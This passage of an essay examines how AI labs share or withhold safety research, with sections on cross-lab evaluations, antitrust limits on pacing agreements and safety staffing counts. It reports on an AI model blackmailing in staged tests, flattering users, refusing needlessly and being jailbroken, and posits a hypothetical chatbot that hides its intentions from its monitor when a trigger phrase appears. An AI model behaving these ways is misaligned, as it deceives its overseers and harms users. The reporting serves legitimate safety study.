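| Friends at other labs, independent evaluators | Public information, and anything the old lab has approved | No protection under SB 53 for passing on confidential information |
| Journalists and the public | Opinions and criticism that reveal no secrets | The same, plus any valid non-disparagement clause |

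Federal law also protects people from trade-secret liability for telling a government official or a lawyer about a secret in confidence, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection applies to former employees, but it doesn't cover disclosures about a danger that is legal.

The recipients in SB 53 do not include independent evaluators such as METR, which may understand a warning about a model much better than an attorney general's office would. The law therefore probably would not have protected Tomek Korbak's communications with METR, whatever they contained, unless OpenAI had authorised them.

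In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. These disclosures can concern dangers to health and safety as well as crimes, and the law sets no minimum number of casualties. A researcher must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, and must meet stricter conditions to go to a newspaper than to the employer or a regulator. DeepMind's clause could not lawfully block such a disclosure, but it could still make someone hesitate, since they would have to judge whether a court would agree that their warning qualified.

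### What organisations choose to withhold

The law limits what individuals may say, but most unpublished safety research is unpublished because an organisation decided to withhold it or never wrote it up.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The article drew on seven current and former research scientists. Some of them said staff often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish, and that the company was most reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or make Gemini look bad beside other models. They also said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared seeming to attack a rival. A person close to DeepMind answered that it routinely publishes security flaws after giving the company responsible a chance to fix them.

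It is unclear from the reports how many safety papers the embargo delayed. DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders about a week before the article, so the rules didn't stop all candid research. But those results were about a method that every lab used, and they didn't make Gemini look worse than its competitors. An embargo can also backfire, because a researcher who leaves over a delayed paper takes its ideas to the next employer.

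Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on whether the company and the world were ready for very powerful AI, left in October 2024 partly because of limits on what he could publish. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but he found that the limits had become too much for him. That background makes him a fairly credible critic, though he worked mainly on policy. In December 2025, Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after concluding that its economic research was turning into advocacy. Neither case shows that OpenAI suppressed a technical safety result.

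Labs generally promise more openness about safety than about capabilities. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing over time, but to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it generally did not publish capabilities work because it did not want to speed up progress. It has published a great deal of safety research. Withholding capabilities work also benefits a company commercially, because it keeps training methods from competitors.

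In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and methods, and was unusually frank in giving both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, is a clearer example of secrecy for the sake of safety because it had no product to protect. In November 2018, its director, Nate Soares, announced that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless someone made a case for releasing them. MIRI was trying to understand the foundations of intelligent systems, and worried that real progress would also help others build dangerous ones. Soares added that researchers could think more freely if they did not have to consider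 whether each idea was safe to share.

Because of the policy, outsiders could not check the work, build on it or tell whether it was going well, and donors had to rely on trust. At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the research had made too little progress and that it was looking for other approaches. Secrecy prevented other researchers from pointing out problems along the way, though it may not have caused the failure. It also leaves little public record of which ideas failed, so someone else may try them again.

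### Commercial, reputational and safety reasons for secrecy

A single finding can give a lab several reasons not to disclose it. Suppose a safety team discovers that its company's chatbot hides its intentions from its monitoring system whenever a request contains an odd phrase. The team then finds a training change that fixes the problem and also makes the model better at long tasks.

The commercial reason for secrecy applies to the fix but not to the flaw itself. Publishing the fix would make rivals' products better as well as safer, so keeping it exclusive is worth a lot to the lab (ΔR in the payoff model). This reason weakens as competitors discover the fix themselves.

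Reputation matters most when a lab is deciding whether to publish the flaw. Customers may be alarmed, journalists will write about it, and a regulator may ask why the company released the model. A lab that cared only about its image would readily announce an improvement in training but leave out how badly the old model had behaved. It would also be much keener to publish a flaw in a competitor's chatbot. Reputation is the hardest of the three reasons to defend, because the people who aren't told about the flaw are the ones using the model.

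The phrase creates the risk of misuse because anyone who knows it could use it to get round the monitor, so the lab should keep it from the public until the fix is in place. Once every copy of the model has the fix, most of the reason for secrecy is gone. With an open-weight model, that could take years or never happen, since nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Safety staff at other labs might still need the phrase to test whether their own models react to it.

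Invented figures for the gains and losses show how far apart the choices can be.

| What the lab releases | Commercial loss | Reputational loss | Harm from misuse | Benefit to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, immediately | 6 | 3 | 8 | 10 | −7 |
| The flaw and the fix, but not the phrase | 6 | 3 | 0 | 10 | +1 |
| Everything, but only to other labs in confidence | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | +3 |
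| A public warning about the flaw, without the fix or phrase | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing in confidence does the most good overall, but it brings the lab a commercial loss of 6, and a lab that counted only its own losses would release nothing. If the fix did not improve the product, that loss might fall to 1. Confidential sharing would then total +8, and the lab would need much less persuading. The danger of misuse rules out only the first option, so it can't justify complete silence here.

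Outsiders can't tell from a paper's absence why a lab withheld it, but the length of the delay can give them a clue. If the lab is concerned about misuse, it should be ready to publish soon after the flaw is fixed, whether that takes two weeks or a year. A fixed six-month wait for every important paper fits commercial secrecy better, because a head start on competitors is useful whatever the paper is about. If a paper never appears although the flaw is long gone and rivals already know the fix, concern for the lab's reputation is a likely explanation, though the researchers may have moved on to other work.

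## Cooperation between rival labs on safety

A lab's managers can also decide to share safety knowledge openly with rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and staff of several labs have written papers together. In autumn 2026 the leading labs discussed a more ambitious step, slowing the development of the most capable models. Personal ties clearly helped with at least one of the joint papers, but it is much less clear that they had anything to do with the agreements between companies.

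### The joint evaluation of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

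Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the API, the interface through which outside developers pay to use a model, and each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. Anthropic could not read the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it had to leave out some tests. The labs showed each other their results before publishing them to avoid misunderstandings.

Anthropic mainly used a Claude-based agent to play difficult users in long conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. Some of the clearest numbers from the two reports are below.

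| What the lab tested | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Factual questions, with limits on tools such as web browsing | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more things up |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations for o3, under 1% for Sonnet 4 |
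| Blackmail in a staged scenario, modified for these models | Anthropic | 9% of attempts for o3, 1% for o4-mini |

Anthropic found that no model was severely misaligned, and judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI found that Claude models were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, but slightly better at following a developer's instructions when a user contradicted those instructions. Each lab reported that its rival did better on something, which makes the results more credible than the comparisons companies usually make.

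The exercise also showed how much know-how it takes to test a competitor's model. Anthropic ran most of its tests in a text-only set-up designed for Claude, where GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with software tools in about 6% of conversations. Bowman and colleagues think the set-up was almost certainly the cause. OpenAI's engineers would probably have known how to avoid the problem.

Neither report explains who proposed the exercise. Bowman and colleagues thank D. Sculley, Kai Xiao and Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for facilitating it. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and worked there with several of Anthropic's future founders. This shared history may have helped, but nobody involved gives it as a reason.

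The cooperation was also narrow. Around the time of the exercise, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service. Zaremba told TechCrunch that the two were unrelated and that he expected competition to stay fierce.

OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and discussed how to make future rounds easier. Any second round has attracted far less notice than the first. Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes so much organising, and thought publishing test materials would be easier to do at scale. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that lets anyone run this kind of automated audit, and tried it on 14 models from several developers without needing its rivals' agreement.

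### Papers with authors at several labs

In July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper on reading models' written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. The joint first authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, then worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Neither organisation sold AI models, which probably made it easier for researchers from rival labs to work together on the paper. The senior authors were Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. Others came from Meta, Amazon, METR and Redwood Research, and all 41 signed as individuals.

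A few people were involved in both the joint evaluation and the position paper. Zaremba and Hobbhahn helped arrange the evaluation and co-wrote the paper. Ethan Perez, another co-author, worked on Anthropic's half of the evaluation, and Samuel Bowman, who led that half, endorsed the paper. The two projects overlapped in time, so either could have helped the other.

OpenAI later hired and then fired Korbak, Balesni and a third author, Jasmine Wang. Their dispute with the company may well make others in similar roles more cautious about talking to outsiders.

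*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, is the best evidence that a working relationship can survive a change of employer. It tested 12 published defences against attacks on language models, and its attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Milad Nasr of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who had written several papers together when both worked at Google, wrote it with others, including researchers who were still at DeepMind. The cooperation between labs grew out of existing working relationships, though on a subject where publishing does a lab little harm.

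### The Frontier Model Forum

Four companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on safety. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in a model or its safeguards that someone could exploit
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a system
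- worrying capabilities, meaning abilities that could help cause large-scale harm.

If one lab finds a trick that defeats its filters on biological weapons, for example, it can warn the others before the trick spreads. The agreement is much less suited to sharing knowledge about how to do alignment training well. The forum doesn't publish what members tell one another, so outsiders can't judge how useful the channel is. The channel's main advantage over friendships between researchers is that an engineer who knows nobody at another lab can still pass on a warning.

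### The safety talks of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same month, a letter asked for the government's help in developing tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) took the letter as a sign that other labs increasingly shared Anthropic's main worry. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to slow down in improving its models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

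Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The talks therefore began before Amodei's essay, and they reportedly included plans for an industry standards body. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that Altman hinted at private conversations with other AI leaders. Nobody has made public what they discussed.

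Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, an exemption from competition law, but Lehane said the companies didn't need one. They may have been talking about different things. According to Miller, Amodei wanted rival labs to be free to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The talks Lehane described seem to have been about safety cooperation rather than slowing down, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* points out. Talks about safety cooperation are much safer legally than talks about joint limits.

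### What antitrust law allows

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or hold back innovation. Felstead (2026) had raised the same problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause with checks on compliance.

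A safety motive may not protect cooperating companies from antitrust law. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was bad for safety. There is also reason to be suspicious of companies that cooperate on safety. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay those controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

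The legal risk depends on what the labs exchange and whether they give up any freedom to compete. The ratings below are rough because a court would look at the details.

| Exchange | Antitrust risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety method | Low | Anyone can use it, and no lab has agreed to do anything |
| Warning rivals about a security flaw | Low | It protects users and need not reveal prices or plans |
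| Testing each other's public models | Low | Each lab still makes its own decisions |
| Agreeing on common safety standards | Moderate | Large labs could choose standards that smaller ones can't afford to meet |
| Telling rivals about launch dates or unreleased models | High | It makes it easier to compete less without a formal deal |
| Agreeing to delay training or releases | High | It restricts output directly |
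| Agreeing not to hire each other's researchers | Very high | US prosecutors can treat it as a crime |

Labs that want to stop losing staff to one another can't simply agree not to recruit each other's employees. Google, Apple and several other companies settled a government case in 2010 over hiring agreements like those in the last row.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and companies that notify the government in advance face lower damages if they lose a suit. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. A lab can slow down on its own without an exemption, but it cannot be sure that its rivals will follow.

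### The lawsuit and the proposed exemption

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

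The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement, and four leaders can endorse the same idea in public without making one. The private talks gave at least three of the companies a chance to make one, but Amodei's request for permission could suggest that the companies had not yet agreed on a slowdown.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. These topics are close to what the Frontier Model Forum already covers, and the exemption doesn't obviously extend to limits on the pace of development. In mid-September, Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. Congress was still considering that bill on 3 December, The Washington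 Sun reported, so the exemption was not yet law. It is unclear whether the bill still contains it.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption and compared them to "moat digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but also suggest how the labs could structure safety talks without one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

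The fear of protecting large companies is reasonable for joint limits on development or expensive standards. It applies less to the senators' proposal, because a warning about a biological threat does little to keep a start-up out of the market. However, the forum's members already exchange such warnings without an exemption, so the proposal may change little beyond easing lawyers' concerns.

### Disclosures in late 2026

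While lawyers argued about joint action, labs took some steps alone. In November, OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next in a text of n tokens, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing between eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the figures show how fast a lab is improving without revealing how.

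OpenAI suggested perplexity as a possible basis for pacing, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote that labs guard the information OpenAI disclosed more closely than almost anything else. His *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) calls the disclosure "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would do the same. He also admits that a limit based on perplexity might suit OpenAI commercially. Such a limit would also be a crude safety measure, because later training and safeguards greatly affect how dangerous a model is.

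On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and was moving more than 100 others. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The companies were responding to each other publicly, but neither had promised to match the other's actions.

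In early December, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to cryptography that can resist quantum computers, Mowshowitz reports. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but they brought forward their own switch to newer standards.

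The two rivals issued a common warning and kept the dangerous details private, which is a good example of cooperation when neither side gains much from acting alone. Nothing in the statement suggests that friendships played a part, and two labs that distrusted each other would have had much the same reasons to sign it.

### Zarkesh's case against Anthropic

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's distrust of its rivals is hindering a slowdown. He joined the company in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team, so he wasn't a safety researcher. He left about three months before publishing his letter, which he dated 26 November and updated on 1 December.

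Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's staff sincerely believe their company will handle powerful AI better than others would. He argues that this belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, which makes it easier to justify weakening a safety commitment that might make it fall behind. His example is a pledge Anthropic has dropped, to stop improving its models under certain conditions even if nobody else did.

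Anthropic's reason for pushing ahead depends partly on the belief that others can't be trusted to lead, so employees who come to think better of Altman or OpenAI also have to ask whether Anthropic's own acceleration is justified. Zarkesh says this gives both the company and its employees an incentive to stay pessimistic about rivals. He believes the resulting hostility has hampered cooperation within the United States and with China.

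The damage matters because no agreement on pacing can cover every case. Even with outside evaluators, each lab would have to trust the others to follow the spirit of the deal when the rules were ambiguous. Anthropic could always find a reasonable objection to a proposed mechanism, and might not be able to tell whether it was objecting to protect safety or its own position.

Zarkesh is right that people at Anthropic can be tempted to justify their own speed by thinking badly of rivals, but what they believe about those rivals may still be true. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology site that summarises Business Insider's coverage, he accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons to distrust OpenAI and says he himself once found OpenAI careless about some risks. Staff at OpenAI or Google could just as easily justify their own speed by thinking badly of Anthropic.

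His claim that Anthropic has lost influence is only partly convincing. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him saying it is hard to lead by example after you have "alienated the people you are trying to influence". But Altman said in September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's lead on letting in independent evaluators, and OpenAI has since announced a version of the policy. Public pressure after the Hugging Face attack may explain this better than respect for Anthropic, but OpenAI evidently didn't have to like Anthropic to copy its policy.

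Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the letter in public. Amodei's essay of 12 September offers a partial reply in its idea of a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. This kind of competition can work between people who dislike each other. An agreement to slow down is harder because each side has to believe the other will keep its word.

### Former colleagues, trust and grudges

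Zarkesh's change of mind is some evidence that personal contact builds trust. After leaving, he had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and concluded that he had been "far too cynical" about Altman. But he had already lost confidence in Anthropic, which may have made him more willing to think well of its rivals.

Knowing a rival lab's leaders does not always lead to trust. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI for more than four years and knows its leaders far better than most of his employees at Anthropic do, but in a June 2026 interview he again gave a lack of trust as a reason for leaving (Business Today, 2026). According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, he told colleagues that the legal battle between Sam Altman and Elon Musk was like the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco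 companies. Employees who had never met Altman were therefore hearing about him from someone with a grievance.

The feud didn't prevent the joint evaluation or the cryptography statement. Junior and mid-level staff can evidently work together while their bosses are on bad terms, at least when the project is small and reveals few commercial secrets. But only the leaders can commit their companies to a slowdown. Zarkesh hopes that Amodei and Altman will talk to each other more, but more contact may not help two people who fell out after working together for years.

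Employees of rival labs have also supported one another without needing to be friends. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter backing Anthropic in its dispute with the US Department of War. The signatories warned that officials were trying to divide the companies, which would work only "if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter solved part of that problem by making the signatories' own views public.

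The role of personal ties is best documented in research papers, where former colleagues such as Nasr and Carlini have kept working together from different labs. The people who arranged the joint evaluation are publicly named, but any claim that friendship made them willing to try it is a guess. There is even less evidence about the 2026 talks. Altman's private conversations with other leaders may have mattered a great deal, or the attack on Hugging Face may have brought the companies together even without them.

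Close ties can also make an agreement look less trustworthy to outsiders. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article hostile to pacing, objects to METR as an evaluator because Open Philanthropy was one of METR's funders. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The article gives no evidence that these connections affected METR's work. But a rival lab would have to rely on the evaluator to tell it whether Anthropic was keeping to a deal, so it could reasonably ask for an evaluator with fewer connections to the company.

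## Staffing counts and the concentration of safety expertise

Nobody knows exactly how many people work on AI safety. Two recent estimates of safety staff at the leading labs differ more than fourfold, largely because they count different kinds of work. The labs employ about a seventh of the world's technical safety staff by one estimate and more than a third by the other.

### The size of the field

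In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety, and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then made an educated guess at the number for each after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

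The guesses erred in both directions. Someone at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, not 10. A researcher at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The list also left out many Chinese groups and most academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation, so an undercount seems more likely. One reader noticed that McAleese had also raised his figures for past years, and inferred that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff. However, McAleese raised those earlier figures partly because he had changed his method.

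McAleese's growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year, is probably too low. He assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, so he counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. If DeepMind started with one and added the rest later, his rate leaves out all of that growth.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for 2026. Growth of 21% would have brought the technical total to about 730 by September. Conference papers suggest a faster rise. A language model that read the titles and abstracts of papers at three big machine-learning conferences classed 744 as safety research in 2025. In 2026 it found 999 at the first two alone. Of the 954 whose full text was available, only 150 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. Much of the growth is therefore among people McAleese's method would miss, though some of them may work on safety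 only occasionally.

### Safety staff at the labs

The labs don't publish the size of their safety teams. When they declined to give figures to a Bloomberg columnist, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai estimated that 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, also published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*).

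Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Its broad count included fellows on temporary contracts, people who look for security flaws in return for rewards, and staff who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. McAleese had counted only teams that seemed to work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and arrived at 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

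OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that Glass.ai's estimates were too low, but gave no numbers of their own. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks, because safety is part of the job on all its key teams. This could well be true, but a company that wanted credit for safety without giving a number anyone could check would say the same thing.

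Reassignments make the totals even less stable. In late 2026, Anthropic moved well over 100 engineers off capabilities work. Depending on how many of them count as safety staff, the move could double Glass.ai's figure for the company without adding any experienced safety researchers to the field.

DeepMind has the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2024, a member of its safety staff said that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible for the teams working on the alignment and dangerous abilities of very powerful AI. That range excluded people working on the safety of current products. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that their DeepMind team now focuses more on getting its methods into production. This shift moves more of the work to engineers who train and run the models, which makes it harder to say who is a safety researcher.

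Olson considers 3.4% alarmingly low. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 11,000 include salespeople, lawyers and administrators, but even a share three times as large would leave safety staff a small minority. Headcount is also a poor guide to what a team can achieve. In one of Olson's own examples, a core team of about a dozen at DeepMind, a company of some 4,000, did most of the Nobel-winning work on protein folding.

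Counting publications instead works no better. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers from their titles. The share about safety fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But the search missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and DeepMind's list includes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots. More fundamentally, labs publish hardly any of their work on making frontier models more capable, so safety can make up a far larger share of their publications than of their actual work.

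### How much of the field the labs employ

McAleese's corrected total for technical staff was 604. The table shows the share of technical staff at the leading labs under four assumptions. The second row replaces his count of 85 people at the labs with Glass.ai's 373, and the last two rows adjust the counts by invented amounts to allow for the criticisms of each.

| Assumption | At the labs | Elsewhere | Labs' share |
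|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's figures | 85 | 519 | 14% |
| Glass.ai's figure for the labs | 373 | 519 | 42% |
| Glass.ai's figure, with twice as many people elsewhere | 373 | 1,038 | 26% |
| Twice Glass.ai's figure for the labs | 746 | 519 | 59% |

The 42% is probably too high, because it is based on a broad definition of safety work for the labs and a narrow one for everybody else. It also compares counts taken six months apart and includes xAI, which was not on McAleese's list. The data therefore support the claim that a few companies employ a large minority of technical safety staff, but not the claim that they employ most of them. The labs' share of conference papers is smaller. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic staff appear on 107, 74 and 51 of about 2,300 safety papers since 2019, or at most about a tenth of them. But much of the labs' work does not appear at conferences. Only nine of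 those papers are about AI control, which is research on limiting the damage a misaligned model could do, although several labs and non-profits work on it.

Concentration in a single company is harder to establish. The UK's AI Security Institute, which is not a lab, was the largest employer on McAleese's list, with 50 technical staff to Anthropic's 40. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, 32% of the total at the four labs. Olson gives no breakdown of the other 254, so another lab could have more than Anthropic. AI staff in general have been moving to Anthropic from its rivals, so any lead it has may be growing, but no published count shows this for safety researchers.

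The evidence of concentration is stronger for cities. Of the 14 organisations on McAleese's list that had at least 15 technical staff, nine have their head offices in the San Francisco Bay Area and three in London. Those 12 accounted for 302 posts, half the field. This assumes that everyone works at head office, which is not strictly true. DeepMind, for example, has safety staff in both places, but the combined total is the same whichever place they are counted in. Including the Chinese groups missing from the list would lower the share.

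Nobody has counted senior researchers by employer, but there are signs that the field depends heavily on a few of them. Research fellowships were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than three times McAleese's count of technical staff, while hiring managers said they lacked experienced researchers to supervise newcomers. Only a few dozen people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. According to Mint, one person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the 84-page document on how the model should behave. If these people are the scarce resource, where a hundred of them work affects the field more than where the next thousand fellowship graduates go.

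### The case for joining a lab

Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 essay on leaving a philanthropic funder for Anthropic concedes many of his opponents' points. He puts the chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits and thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He also believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try. He joined anyway because he thought, without being certain, that he could do more good there than elsewhere.

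The decision depends on what would have happened without the new recruit. Let A be the good a researcher does at the lab and B the good that the lab's next choice would have done in the same job. Let C be the harm the researcher causes by adding to the lab's reputation or speed, and D the good they would have done outside, after allowing for whoever takes that job instead. Joining is worthwhile if

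A − B − C − D > 0.

With A = 10, C = 1 and D = 4, a researcher should join if the lab's next choice would have achieved 3, but not if that person would have achieved 7. So a brilliant researcher may be wrong to join a lab with plenty of other good applicants, and a merely competent one may be right to join if nobody else wants the job.

Access to unreleased models raises A. DeepMind's safety team has cited both this access and its computing power when recruiting. Access matters a lot for experiments on how a model learns to deceive during training, since outsiders rarely see a frontier model until training is over. If Shlegeris is right that inside information gives only about 2.5 months of foresight, access matters less to someone who mainly wants to know what is coming. Computing power is the strongest practical argument, for the same reasons that several of OpenAI's alignment researchers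 went to Anthropic rather than a university.

Insiders may also influence decisions. Carlsmith went to help write the constitution, the kind of document few outsiders can shape. Practical knowledge of the whole system also helps. Rohin Shah, who heads DeepMind's safety and alignment team, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that a single set of model weights has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints at once. A change that makes the model safer can interfere with several other constraints in ways nobody predicted, so even if an outsider proposes the change, someone inside has to make it work.

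Staff also have leverage because they can leave. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that labs give way to internal objections partly because they fear employees will decide they are working for the bad guys. The threat of leaving depends on having somewhere else to go, so a safety researcher whom several rivals would hire is in a much better position to object than one whose skills are useful only to their current employer.

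But safety researchers can lose their influence within a lab. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people focused on the safety of very powerful AI. He thought the turning point was November 2023, when Sam Altman returned as chief executive and three board members concerned with that subject lost their seats. Carlsmith himself is wary of any argument for joining Anthropic that relies on the company doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. That is a large concession, since the decisions that matter most for safety may be those that would cost the company heavily.

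### The case against

A respected safety researcher's arrival makes a lab look more trustworthy. Carlsmith accepts that this will happen to some extent, and wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement was. Few recruits publish anything similar, and most customers and politicians will never read such essays. They will only notice that a well-known critic has joined. The size of this effect is unknown, though it is surely close to zero for a junior researcher.

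More evidence supports the charge that safety researchers speed up the race. Critics of Anthropic point out that several of its founders did safety research at OpenAI while helping to build its early language models. Carlsmith agrees that they accelerated capabilities, but thinks parts of the safety community have been too fastidious about avoiding this. He argues that today's AI industry would look worse without Anthropic. The weakness of this comparison, as he acknowledges, is that Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing something else. If 100 of its safety researchers had spread out among governments, universities and its rivals, the world without Anthropic might look better than he imagines.

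He also rejects the argument that Anthropic should stop because everyone would be better off if all the labs did. Some competitors have made it clear that they would carry on even if Anthropic stopped. This is a good reply to a demand that Anthropic shut down on its own, but it doesn't show that a particular researcher should help the company go faster.

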